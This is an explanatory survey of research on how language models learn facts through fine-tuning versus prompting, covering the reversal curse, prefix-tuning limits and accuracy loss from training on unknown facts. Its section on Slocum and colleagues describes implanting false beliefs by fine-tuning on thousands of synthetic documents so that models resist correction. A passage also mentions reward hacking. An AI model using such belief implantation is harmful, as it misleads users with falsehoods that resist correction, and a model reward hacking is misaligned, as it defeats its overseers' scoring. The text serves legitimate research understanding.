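Anyone who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can also say who directed *A Journey Through Time*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that fine-tuned models can't. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about made-up celebrities, each in 30 different wordings. For 30 of the celebrities, the name always came before the description. For another 30, the description came first. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements can be turned round. The largest GPT-3,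 with 175 billion weights, then answered new questions as follows:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly a matter of scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

Berglund and colleagues also measured the probability of the right name after each description, because a model might have learned something about the reversed fact without producing it. That probability was no higher than for a random name from the training data. The result was the same with other model sizes, other training settings and a larger dataset with 100 wordings per fact.

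Putting the statement in the prompt removed the problem. Given three solved examples, all four sizes of GPT-3 reversed nearly every fact, and the lowest score was 96.7%. The test was easy because the answer appeared right before the question.

Berglund and colleagues also trained a soft prompt on 30 wordings of the Barrington fact, using a Llama model with 7 billion weights. They initialised the prompt's vectors with the words of the fact itself, so training started close to a written statement. The trained prompt worked well on new wordings in the original order. In the reverse order, the right description made Barrington's name no more likely than an unrelated one did. The model's own weights never changed, so the failure can't come simply from storing a fact in them. It may have more to do with learning the fact by gradient descent on text in one order, though this test covered only one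 fact and one small model.

Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation along those lines. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." makes the title more probable after her name. The update can do this by changing what the network adds to the vector for "Barrington", which fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall. That update doesn't train the network to add her name to the vector for the title. When the name and title are both in the prompt, the model can use attention to retrieve either one from the other.

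Real facts show a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is less conclusive, because outsiders don't know how often each order of the names appeared in GPT-4's training data.

The reversal curse depends on the type of training. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal test for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. A modified fine-tuning procedure raised Llama's score by about 70 points. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found no reversal curse in a diffusion language model, which uses text on both sides of a gap, at any amount of data tested. Developers can also reduce the curse by changing the text while keeping ordinary next-word training. In *Reverse Training to Nurse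 the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly improved performance on reversal tasks by training on every passage both forwards and backwards, leaving chosen pieces such as names intact.

### Combining a fact with others

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a fairer comparison by giving both routes the same data. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or put the dataset in its prompt, then checked which of several possible answers the model made most probable. They used four datasets:

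- the 3,600 sentences about celebrities from the reversal experiment;
- 100 comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the model had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp;
- 69 syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", from which it follows that all troff are yomp;
- 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, which copy real relationships (dogs are mammals, mammals are warm-blooded) but replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words.

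On the celebrities, the model reversed the facts almost perfectly when the dataset was in its prompt, but almost never after plain fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names because it always chose names that had appeared at the end of training sentences, whatever the question. Its near-zero score therefore reflects this bias as well as a missing association.

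The prompt's advantage was smaller on the nonsense comparisons and large on the syllogisms, although fine-tuning did beat chance on the syllogisms. On the articles it was moderate, and the prompt did better even on simple rewordings of the training facts. The prompt helped very little with categories that had only one fact in the data. Fine-tuning alone also produced some correct reversals on the articles. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could also reach the answer through related facts. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings has some reason to connect eagles with birds, even if it has only seen "birds include eagles".

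The advantage of putting facts in the prompt also depends on how well the model uses a long prompt. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model did considerably worse with the data in its prompt. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because longer prompts caused interference. A smaller version of Gemini, with 8 billion weights, did worse with the data in its prompt than after plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms.

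These limits matter for retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of documents and puts relevant passages into the prompt. In all these experiments, the necessary facts were already in the prompt. A real system would also have to find them, and a question that combines two facts may need two separate passages. So the results show only how well a model can use facts once they have been retrieved.

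Lampinen and colleagues then used the prompt's strength to improve fine-tuning. They had a model write out what follows from the training data and added these inferences to the data. In one prompt, they gave the model a single sentence at a time and asked for rewordings and reversals. In another, they included the whole dataset and asked for conclusions that link one document to the rest. Fine-tuning on the expanded data did about as well as putting the data in the prompt on the celebrities, and better in many of the tests on the articles.

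But a model trained on added inferences may have learned them as extra facts. If the expanded data contains "The director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington", the model doesn't need to reverse the original fact. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested this with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. They fine-tuned it on two sets of facts but added inferences for only one. On the other set, it did no better than a model fine-tuned without added inferences. On the expanded set, it improved even on strict reversals, where the model can't reach the answer by another route, but they attribute that gain to test questions that also appeared in the added data.

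The paper's remedy was to use reinforcement learning to train the model to write out its reasoning before answering. To answer a question about troff, such a model can recall and write down that all troff are glon, do the same for the fact that all glon are yomp, and then combine the two. Both facts are then in its context, just as if a user had supplied them. On syllogisms, this worked about as well as putting the whole dataset in the prompt, and it carried over to the second set of facts.

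Strict reversals remained much harder when the facts were trained in than when they were in the prompt. Given a description, the model can't recall the name directly, so it has to propose names and check each one by recalling its description. Chaudhry and colleagues found these checks unreliable. Written reasoning can combine facts that the model has already recalled, but it helps less when the question doesn't lead the model to recall the right fact.

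A model may also have stored a fact during training even if it answers a question about it wrongly. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that models trained identically on the same new facts can retrieve them differently, depending on which forms of request they were trained on earlier. The experiments used controlled training data, so learning from ordinary text may work differently.

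### Keeping a fact when challenged

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a user disputes the new fact, which none of those experiments did. It used 24 false facts, many of which conflict with what the model has already learned. One is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers sorted the facts into four groups by how hard they expected each fact to be to implant: events after the model's training data ended (which nothing in that data contradicts), false versions of earlier events, subtle technical errors, and flagrant falsehoods such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

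For each fact they wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. They then implanted the fact in Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) in three ways:

1. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and they kept the one that worked best.
2. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, a method that calculates a change to particular weight matrices so that a subject leads to a different answer. They broke the description into single-sentence facts and edited in each one.
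3. For training on synthetic documents, a language model wrote 40,000 texts that treat the fact as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned with LoRA.

A model "believes" a fact here if it behaves as if the fact were true. "Belief depth" is measured by how general and robust the belief is, and by the model's internal representations.

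Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. Tests included writing software for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Prompting and document training both did well, except on the flagrant falsehoods in practical tasks. Direct editing did poorly, often changing one consequence of the fact without making the model's answers consistent.

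Slocum and colleagues tested robustness, meaning whether a model keeps to the fact when challenged. They told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumes the fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. Models given the fact in the prompt often gave it up. Models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some argued back, citing details from the invented world. Flagrantly false facts were less robust. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

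One test used probes trained on the model's internal vectors to separate true statements from false ones. By this test, both prompting and document training made most of the implanted facts look true and the original facts look false. A stricter test, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, searched for any pattern that distinguished implanted falsehoods from truths and also worked on unfamiliar topics. It detected most of the falsehoods and missed only some implanted by document training: all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The probe may have been detecting the style of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than normal web pages, so detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact.

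The challenges therefore distinguish prompting from training more clearly than the standard probes do, but they are a different task for each model. A prompted model has both the false fact and the objection in its context, while its weights still favour the true fact. A trained model's weights favour the false fact, so the objection has to override them.

A robust belief can also be false. A trained-in claim that resists correction is useful if it is true and harmful if it is false, so a model should give up a false claim about cake temperatures when someone points out the mistake. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives another reason to interpret these measures cautiously. It adapts them to a belief about reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and reports that implanting the belief doesn't protect a model from the wider misbehaviour that training on reward hacking can cause.

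### How much of the difference comes from the data?

Lampinen's results seem to favour prompting and Slocum's seem to favour training, but the two experiments mostly measure different things. Lampinen's facts about an invented film director contradicted nothing the model had already learned, and nobody disputed them, whereas Slocum's claim about cakes conflicted with a fact already in the weights. Both experiments tested whether the model could use a new fact in further reasoning. On that test, document training did about as well as prompting in Slocum's experiment, while plain fine-tuning did worse than prompting in Lampinen's.

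Varied training data explains much of that improvement. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only how many different instructions they used to generate them. With the least variety, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. The model answered direct questions about the fact equally well at every level of variety, but used the fact much more in indirect tasks when the documents were varied.

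When a fact is trained in, the training data needs to cover the ways the fact will later be used, and rewording alone doesn't do this. The paraphrases used by Berglund and colleagues always kept the name and description in the same order, and even 100 per fact produced no reversals. The data added by Lampinen and colleagues stated the reversals and other consequences outright. A fact in the prompt doesn't need this coverage, so the choice between prompting and training still matters in practice.

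The difference in robustness is harder to explain because Slocum and colleagues compared one system prompt with about 20 million tokens of training documents per fact. Smaller collections worked for the more plausible facts, but the model usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents before it started to treat a fact as true. Their experiment therefore can't separate the effect of changing the weights from the effect of repeating the claim thousands of times.

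Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on synthetic documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in a marked field before the text. They then put a fact the model had never trained on in the same field and measured how often the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. How a model treats a fact in its prompt therefore depends heavily on how earlier training taught it to use such text.

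Some of that increase comes from the model no longer citing the prompt. In a smaller test, 30% of the original model's answers went along with the fact, but only 8% did so without citing the prompt. A user checking an answer would usually prefer the citation. The new test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made them easier.

On questions about causes and on rough numerical estimates, the model given a fact in its prompt did nearly as well as separate models each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact, except for events after its original training data. When users contradicted the fact, the separately trained models were more likely to keep affirming it. Training on a specific fact may therefore make a model's answers more resistant to contradiction than prompting does, though the separately trained models were also given far more text about each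 fact.

Sutradhar and Roger also found that training for each fact separately weakened the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, while their shared model mostly kept this ability. At the learning rate they chose, a fact affected the shared model only when it was in the prompt, but at twice that rate, training made the model assert the fact even when the prompt left it out.

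## What can a prompt or a soft prefix change inside the network?

In the first attention layer, text or vectors placed ahead of a question can only take a share of the question tokens' attention and add something to the layer's output. They can't change how those tokens divide the rest of their attention among one another. Petrov and colleagues proved this in 2023 and concluded that prompts and soft prefixes can bring out skills a model already has but can't teach it entirely new ones.

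The proof holds exactly for only one layer. In later layers a prefix can change attention, and some networks can compute almost any function given the right prefix. These results are mostly about the site of a change (which part of the network it affects) and its kind (whether it selects or rewrites what the model has stored), and much less about its scope.

### One prefix vector in one attention layer

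Take one token of a question and one attention head. Let e₁ to eₙ be the exponentials of its query-key scores with the tokens it can attend to. Softmax divides each by the total, so the attention that token j receives is

Aⱼ = eⱼ / (e₁ + … + eₙ)

A prefix vector adds one more number, e₀, to the total. It leaves the other numbers alone, because the query and key matrices are frozen and nothing has yet altered the vectors of the question's tokens. Let α be the share of attention that now goes to the prefix, e₀ / (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₙ). Then

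new Aⱼ = eⱼ / (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₙ) = (1 − α)Aⱼ

Suppose that without a prefix, a token gives attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three tokens, and that adding a prefix takes up half of its attention. The weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first token still gets twice as much attention as the second and six times as much as the third. No choice of prefix vector can change those ratios.

The head's original output, t, is a weighted sum of value vectors. All the old weights shrink by the same factor, so

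new t = (1 − α)t + αv

where v is the prefix's own value vector. The question can't alter v, only α. If t is (4, 0), v is (0, 2) and α is a half, the new output is (2, 1). If another token has the same t but gives the prefix only a tenth of its attention, its new output is (3.6, 0.2). In both cases the output moves towards the same point, by different amounts. Petrov and colleagues call this push a bias.

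Fine-tuning is much less restricted. Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices, so changing these matrices can reverse the order of the attention weights. Changing the value matrix also alters what each token contributes to the output.

| | Attention to prefix | Attention to the three tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | t |
| With one prefix vector | 0.5 | 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 | Half t, half v |
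| Fine-tuned (one possible result) | None | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | A new mix of new value vectors |

Petrov and colleagues checked both equations on a head in the first layer of LLaMA. When they removed the prefix's share of the attention and rescaled the rest to sum to one, they recovered the original attention pattern. The algebra wasn't new. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) pointed out that prefix-tuning changes only each head's attention output, and *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) derived the same weighted mix for longer prefixes. Petrov and colleagues added the argument about which tasks this rules out.

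In a longer prefix, each vector has its own value vector and receives its own share of attention. The question can then change the direction of the push as well as its size, by shifting attention among the prefix vectors. Trained prefixes seem to make little use of this. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix for GPT-2 to classify emotions. In the first layer, each vector's share of attention was nearly constant across inputs, so the ten acted much like one. In the third layer, the shares of three vectors varied widely. Petrov and colleagues suspect that a prefix vector's two functions conflict, because the same trained numbers determine both how much attention it attracts and the direction of its push.

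A written prompt is a special case of a prefix, so the first-layer limit applies to it too. The limit doesn't necessarily apply to instructions placed after the content, because their tokens can attend to everything before them, so their vectors in deeper layers depend on the content.

### Selecting a skill and learning a new one

Petrov and colleagues used small transformers and sequences of digits to test what a model can learn from a prefix. They first trained a one-layer, one-head model to sort ten digits in ascending order, and it sorted 91% of sequences perfectly. They then trained it to sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85%, and training a single prefix vector reached 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first. Descending order requires the opposite attention pattern, which a prefix can't produce in a one-layer model.

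The prefix did have an effect, however, since the model also scored 0% on ascending order while it was attached. Full fine-tuning reduced ascending accuracy to 0% too, but the fine-tuned copy has lost the old skill, while the prefix-tuned model recovers it once the prefix is removed.

In the second experiment, a model with one layer and four heads was pre-trained on four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. The input didn't indicate which task to perform, so the model was right about a quarter of the time on each. With a prefix trained for one task, it scored between 90% and 98% on that task and at most 1% on any of the others.

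Petrov and colleagues think the attention layer works on all four solutions in parallel and puts them in different parts of the vector, and that the prefix's push then determines which one the feed-forward layer selects. The vectors at the last input position fit this account. They formed separate clusters for the four tasks when the model had prefixes, but didn't indicate which task it was about to do when it had none.

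In a third experiment, Petrov and colleagues pre-trained a 40-layer model on the same four tasks, then trained ten-vector prefixes for two tasks that were absent from pre-training. The model reached 93% on sorting the digits in ascending order and adding one to each, which combines two skills it already had. It reached 1% on the "double histogram", which replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so 2, 5, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2. None of the pre-training tasks involved counting.

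The double histogram isn't hard for a transformer, since two layers with two heads can solve it exactly. In a four-layer model with the same pre-training, rank-1 LoRA reached 92% while a twelve-vector prefix with exactly as many parameters got 0%, so the number of trainable parameters wasn't the obstacle either.

That LoRA result also complicates Petrov and colleagues' explanation. They say the double histogram needs new attention patterns, but they applied LoRA only to the feed-forward layers and left the query, key and value matrices frozen. Changing the feed-forward weights alters the vectors that reach the next attention layer, and this was evidently enough. So the prefix can't have failed only because the attention matrices were frozen. It also had much less control over the vectors those matrices receive.

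### What happens in later layers

The ratios between content tokens are sure to stay fixed only while the tokens' own vectors are unchanged. After the first layer, each vector already contains some of the prefix's push. Petrov and colleagues worked out the consequences for two attention layers with nothing between them. Before softmax, the second layer's score between token i and token j becomes a weighted sum of four scores:

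- the score of v with itself;
- the score of token i with v;
- the score of v with token j;
- the original score of token i with token j.

The weights depend on how much tokens i and j attended to the prefix in the first layer. The score of v with token j can change the ratios, because it raises attention to any token that matches v well. For example, a prefix might make the other tokens attend more to place names. But apart from the weights, none of the new scores involves both tokens, so a prefix has no direct way to create a new pairing, such as making people's names attend to dates while verbs attend to places. Fine-tuning can create one by changing the query and key matrices.

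No one has extended the proof to real models, which have many more attention layers, with feed-forward layers between them. Petrov and colleagues argue that the limits probably persist, because a prefix vector interacts with each token only through a single number, its attention score, and all mixing between the question's tokens still goes through frozen weights. They leave open how far this applies to large models with broad pre-training.

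Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, examined final-layer attention in two larger models, a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 and a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5. They left out the attention weights on the prefix positions and rescaled the rest. With a trained prefix, the pattern over the real tokens differed markedly from the original. They present this as evidence against Petrov and colleagues' explanation of why prefixes perform badly. The result doesn't contradict Petrov and colleagues' proof, because the final layer receives vectors that the prefix has already changed in earlier layers. The evidence is also thin, because they inspected only one example from each of two datasets.

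They also measured how much each method changed the vectors inside Qwen. On their similarity scale, a score of 1 means the trained model's vectors at layer 18 have the same structure as the original model's.

| Method | Similarity to the original model |
|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.998 |
| Prefix of 16 vectors | 0.880 |
| Prefix of 32 vectors | 0.824 |
| Prefix of 64 vectors | 0.796 |

The prefixes changed the model's internal vectors far more than LoRA did, even though they left every original weight unchanged. This is evidence against calling prompts "local" in the sense that they disturb only a small part of the network. But a large change isn't necessarily useful, and the prefix-tuned models performed worse than the LoRA models in the same paper.

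### How much a prefix could do in principle

Petrov and colleagues used LLaMA to measure how much more a soft prompt can express than a written one. They prompted the model with each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and got 24,426 different continuations. By varying one soft vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, without searching exhaustively.

Petrov and colleagues also proved that a soft vector can control how a suitable model responds to a question. With a three-token vocabulary and one-token questions and answers, there are 27 ways to assign an answer to each question. A one-token written prompt can select at most three of these, but in a specially built transformer one soft vector can select any of the 27. The vector works as a lookup table with one entry for each possible question, and the network only has to retrieve the right entry. They note that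 ordinary models don't work like this.

Prefix-tuning also outperforms soft prompts in practice. When Li and Liang trained vectors only at the input instead of at every layer, performance dropped significantly. They treat this result as an upper bound on the performance of written prompts, whose input vectors must be embeddings of real words.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) later proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a prefix on a single attention head can be enough to approximate any continuous function, which seems to contradict their earlier paper. They also gave bounds on the prefix length needed for a given precision. According to a review, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the sequence length for functions from one sequence to another.

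Both papers can be right, because the later theorem shows that a frozen transformer *can* have this property, and many won't. In the 2023 paper's example of one that doesn't, a feed-forward layer destroys all information about the input, and no prefix can restore it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that it isn't clear whether training on typical data produces models with the universal property. An earlier proof required unrealistically large models, with every possible function already encoded in the weights.

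More recently, Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that one attention layer with random weights and no pre-training can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given the right soft prompt. Their construction copies kernel regression, a classical statistical method that estimates an unknown value by averaging known values, with more weight on those from similar inputs. Softmax attention also takes a weighted average, so a prompt can make the layer do the same calculation.

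A random network has no skills to elicit, so here the prompt itself has to supply the function. The attention mechanism therefore doesn't restrict prefixes to eliciting skills the network already has. Hsu and Lai calculate the prompt's vectors directly instead of training them, and there is a trade-off between the size of those vectors, the length of the prompt and the width of the network. Their proof therefore doesn't show that ordinary prefix-tuning would find such a prompt for a language model.

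*Ask, and it shall be given* proves that written prompts can also make one specially designed transformer of finite size compute any computable function. The prompt for each function acts as a program that the transformer runs.

Other proofs set limits on what a prompt can hold:

- *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) deals with written prompts. For some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers from written prompts whose length grows only polynomially. Prompts much longer than the task have a different problem, in which the model gives the same answer, taken straight from the prompt, to every question with the same length and last token.
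- *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that there is an upper bound on how much new information a transformer can learn from a soft prompt, however long the prompt is.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) also derives limits on prompting, but without relying on the details of attention. It treats a pre-trained model as a Bayesian predictor. Pre-training gives the model a prior over tasks, and a prompt is evidence that updates this prior. For example, suppose a model is pre-trained on flips of coins with every possible bias, all equally common. A prompt of 80 heads and 20 tails will make it predict heads about 80% of the time. But no sequence of flips can make it assign probability only to biases of 20% and 80%, because evidence for both also supports the values between them. Genewein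 and colleagues conclude that some limits of prompting can only be overcome by changing the weights.

For factual accuracy, the particular model an operator has matters more than these theorems. They show that a prefix can sometimes do something new, but they give little reason to expect that a short trained prefix will teach an ordinary model a new procedure. In Petrov and colleagues' experiments, it failed to do so.

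### Moving the prefix out of the attention head

Wang and colleagues blame the poor performance of prefixes on α, the prefix's share of attention. A high α weakens the question's contribution, and a low α weakens the prefix's. α depends partly on the length of the input. If every position had the same attention score, a prefix of 32 vectors would receive half the attention with a 32-token question, but only 1% with 3,168 tokens of input. A prefix trained on short questions could therefore lose most of its influence when a user pastes in a long document or the model writes a long chain of reasoning.

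Their alternative, which they first called Prefix-Tuning+ and later PrefixMemory-Tuning, takes the prefix out of the softmax:

new t = t + φ(q)M

Here q is the current token's query vector, φ is a fixed nonlinear function and M is a trained matrix. The original output t keeps its full strength, and the addition no longer competes with the input for attention. M also lets the addition vary in more directions. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of Qwen's final attention layer, the changes from ordinary prefix-tuning were concentrated in a few directions, while those from the new method were spread over many.

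They trained two models on classification tasks with one example per category. The tasks were recognising emotions in Reddit comments, sorting Wikipedia abstracts into types, and answering multiple-choice questions about dates. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, emotions | 5.6 | 36.2 | 32.7 | 45.2 |
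| Llama 2, Wikipedia types | 61.3 | 90.1 | 92.6 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2, dates | 21.3 | 67.4 | 38.8 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5, emotions | 21.2 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, Wikipedia types | 82.0 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5, dates | 52.0 | 61.4 | 67.4 | 76.6 |

PrefixMemory-Tuning beat ordinary prefix-tuning by 29.4 percentage points on average and LoRA by 8.1. The training sets had only six to 28 examples, so the ranking might change with more data. The comparison may also be unfair to ordinary prefix-tuning, because Wang and colleagues report a constant learning rate of 0.00002, far below the starting rate that Méloux and Cerisara used for prefixes.

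The improvement doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the softmax either, because the new method also replaces the prefix vectors with a more flexible matrix, M. It's debatable whether the result is still a prefix, because M doesn't occupy any positions in the input and an operator would load it along with the model, like a LoRA addition. Wang and colleagues note that if φ were trainable too, the addition would amount to a small feed-forward layer. Whether a method changes the context or the network therefore depends partly on how it is designed. A later section covers whether every prompt has an equivalent change to the weights.

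The paper doesn't test factual recall, and it says that measuring how much new knowledge the method can acquire would take experiments with much more data.

### What this means for facts

Petrov and colleagues' experiments test sorting and counting, which are procedures. Unlike a procedure, a new fact may be usable without any new attention pattern, so their hypothesis that a prefix "cannot be used to gain new knowledge" goes further than their evidence, at least for facts.

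The evidence makes it plausible that prompts elicit stored facts. In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, feed-forward layers add associations and attention retrieves them. A prefix changes the vectors that enter the feed-forward layers, and from the second layer on it can also change the attention. It could therefore make the model more likely to output one stored association than another, much as a prefix selected one of four tasks in the toy model. This would explain why the answer to a MaybeKnown question depends on which examples come before it, though none of these experiments traced such a case through the network.

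If the prompt states the answer, the model doesn't need to have stored it, because it can use its existing ability to find and copy text. Suppose a prompt names twenty invented directors and the work each one directed. Each token of the prompt has its own value vector. A question about Daphne Barrington can give most of its attention to the tokens of *A Journey Through Time*, so their value vectors enter the output and the model can copy the title. A question about another director draws on other tokens. The first-layer limit allows this because it fixes only the ratios of attention among the question's own tokens, not how much attention they give to each part of the prompt.

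A soft prefix can in principle do the same with learned vectors, which would explain how Méloux and Cerisara's prefixes could hold some new facts. But a prefix can't hold answers to questions its training never covered, which is another reason to attribute Siddiqui and colleagues' gain on WebQuestions to elicitation.

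## Why does training on some facts change answers about others?

Fine-tuning a model on facts it can't already recall can make it worse at answering other questions, including ones it answered correctly before. The leading explanation is that this training reduces the model's attention to the subject of a question, so it gives a generic answer for that type of question. A proof shows that this can happen in a one-layer network, and measurements in larger models mostly fit the explanation. Accuracy drops most on questions worded like those in the training data.

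### Mixing known and unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They sorted questions from EntityQuestions with SLiCK, then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. Every answer in these sets was true. They trained all of PaLM 2-S's weights for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model answered every training question correctly. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training data, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pre-training.

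The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions usually peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Up to then the unknown facts did no harm, since leaving them out of the data gave almost the same accuracy. After that, accuracy fell as the model learned them, and it fell further when the data contained more of them. A simple formula fitted the results across all the training sets and epochs quite well:

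accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the number of known facts the model has learned so far divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same ratio for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it.

When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best epoch to 55.8% at the end. With only WeaklyKnown facts, it fell from 95.0% to 73.5%. So the harm depends on how reliably the model could already answer questions about the training facts, and a fact doesn't have to be completely new to cause it.

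Accuracy also fell on seven relations that Gekhman and colleagues had kept out of training, by up to six percentage points, compared with up to 14 on the relations used in training. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places can therefore lead to false answers about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general tendency to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. This describes the behaviour but doesn't explain how it arises, and they didn't test whether the model had lost the old facts or had just stopped producing them.

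When half the training facts were unknown to the model, replacing their answers with "I don't know" kept accuracy on attempted questions at 61.8% from the best epoch to the last. By the last epoch, the model attempted only 55.6% of the questions. It answered 34% of all questions correctly and 21% incorrectly, compared with 38.8% and 61% for the model trained on the real answers.

### How one training step can affect every subject

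Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) proposed a mechanism in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*. They analysed a transformer with a single attention head and no feed-forward layer. It reads two tokens: a subject *s*, such as Scott McGrew, and a question token *p*, representing a question such as "What is this person's occupation?"

The value matrix works as a store of facts, because it turns each token into a list of scores for the possible answers. The query and key matrices determine how much each token counts. The final score of an answer *x* is

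score(*x*) = Aₛ · *s*'s score for *x* + Aₚ · *p*'s score for *x*

where Aₛ and Aₚ are the attention weights on the two tokens and sum to one. Softmax turns the final scores into probabilities. Ghosal and colleagues define the salience of a fact as the subject's score for the right answer. They prove that the more often a fact appears in pre-training, the higher its guaranteed minimum salience, under certain assumptions about the training.

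Suppose the developer now fine-tunes this network on one question and its right answer. For each token, take its score for the right answer and subtract its average score over all answers, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each one. The result measures how much the token helps to correct the model's current prediction. Call it s_rel for the subject and p_rel for the question token. The training step then changes the attention scores in proportion to

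s_rel − p_rel

A training step on one fact can change how much attention the model gives to the subjects of other facts. The question token attends to itself as well as to the subject, and its attention score for itself is the same whatever the subject. Because the softmax turns these scores into shares of attention, a step that raises the question token's score for itself reduces the share for every subject that appears with that token, and a step that lowers the score increases it.

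This example uses invented scores and only two possible answers, "actor" and "journalist". The question token gives "actor" a score of 2 and "journalist" 0, because most training answers so far have been "actor". Attention starts out equal. The table shows one training step on an obscure actor and another on a much better-known actor, both from PopQA.

| Training fact | Subject's score for "actor" | Probability of "actor" | s_rel | p_rel | Attention to all subjects |
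|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edwin Wallock, actor | 0.5 | 78% | 0.11 | 0.45 | Falls |
| Vanessa Angel, actor | 4 | 95% | 0.19 | 0.09 | Rises |

For Wallock, the question token helps more than his name, so the network learns to rely on that token, while for Angel the name helps more.

Scott McGrew is a journalist who doesn't appear in this training data. Suppose his name gives "journalist" a score of 3 and "actor" a score of 0. With equal attention, "journalist" gets 1.5 and "actor" gets 1, so the model answers correctly. If many training steps like Wallock's reduce attention to subjects to 0.3, "journalist" gets 0.9 and "actor" gets 1.4. The model now answers "actor", although McGrew's stored score for "journalist" is still 3.

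More generally, the network gets a fact wrong once

Aₛ / Aₚ < d / S

Here S is the fact's salience, and d is the gap between the question token's highest score and its score for the right answer. For McGrew, d/S is 2/3, so the threshold is Aₛ = 0.4. If the fact about him had a salience of 6, the model would get it right until Aₛ fell below 0.25. The model is therefore most likely to start getting little-known facts wrong, and training on other little-known facts is most likely to cause this.

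The proof doesn't cover everything Gekhman and colleagues observed. In this network each type of question has its own token, and the tokens' embeddings are at right angles, so a training step on occupations has no effect on attention in questions about birthplaces. Ghosal and colleagues point out that the argument applies whenever the last token of the prompt isn't specific to the subject. Real questions of different types often end in the same tokens, such as a question mark, so the effect could spread from one type to another. The proof also considers only changes to attention, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes the value matrix too.

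### Tests on Llama and Mistral

To test the idea on a real model, Ghosal and colleagues took PopQA questions about countries, sports and occupations and kept only those with the answers "USA", "soccer" and "actor". They fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the half with the most popular subjects and another on the half with the least popular. Both copies saw the same answers to the same types of question. The test questions all had other answers, so a model that always guessed "actor" would get nothing right.

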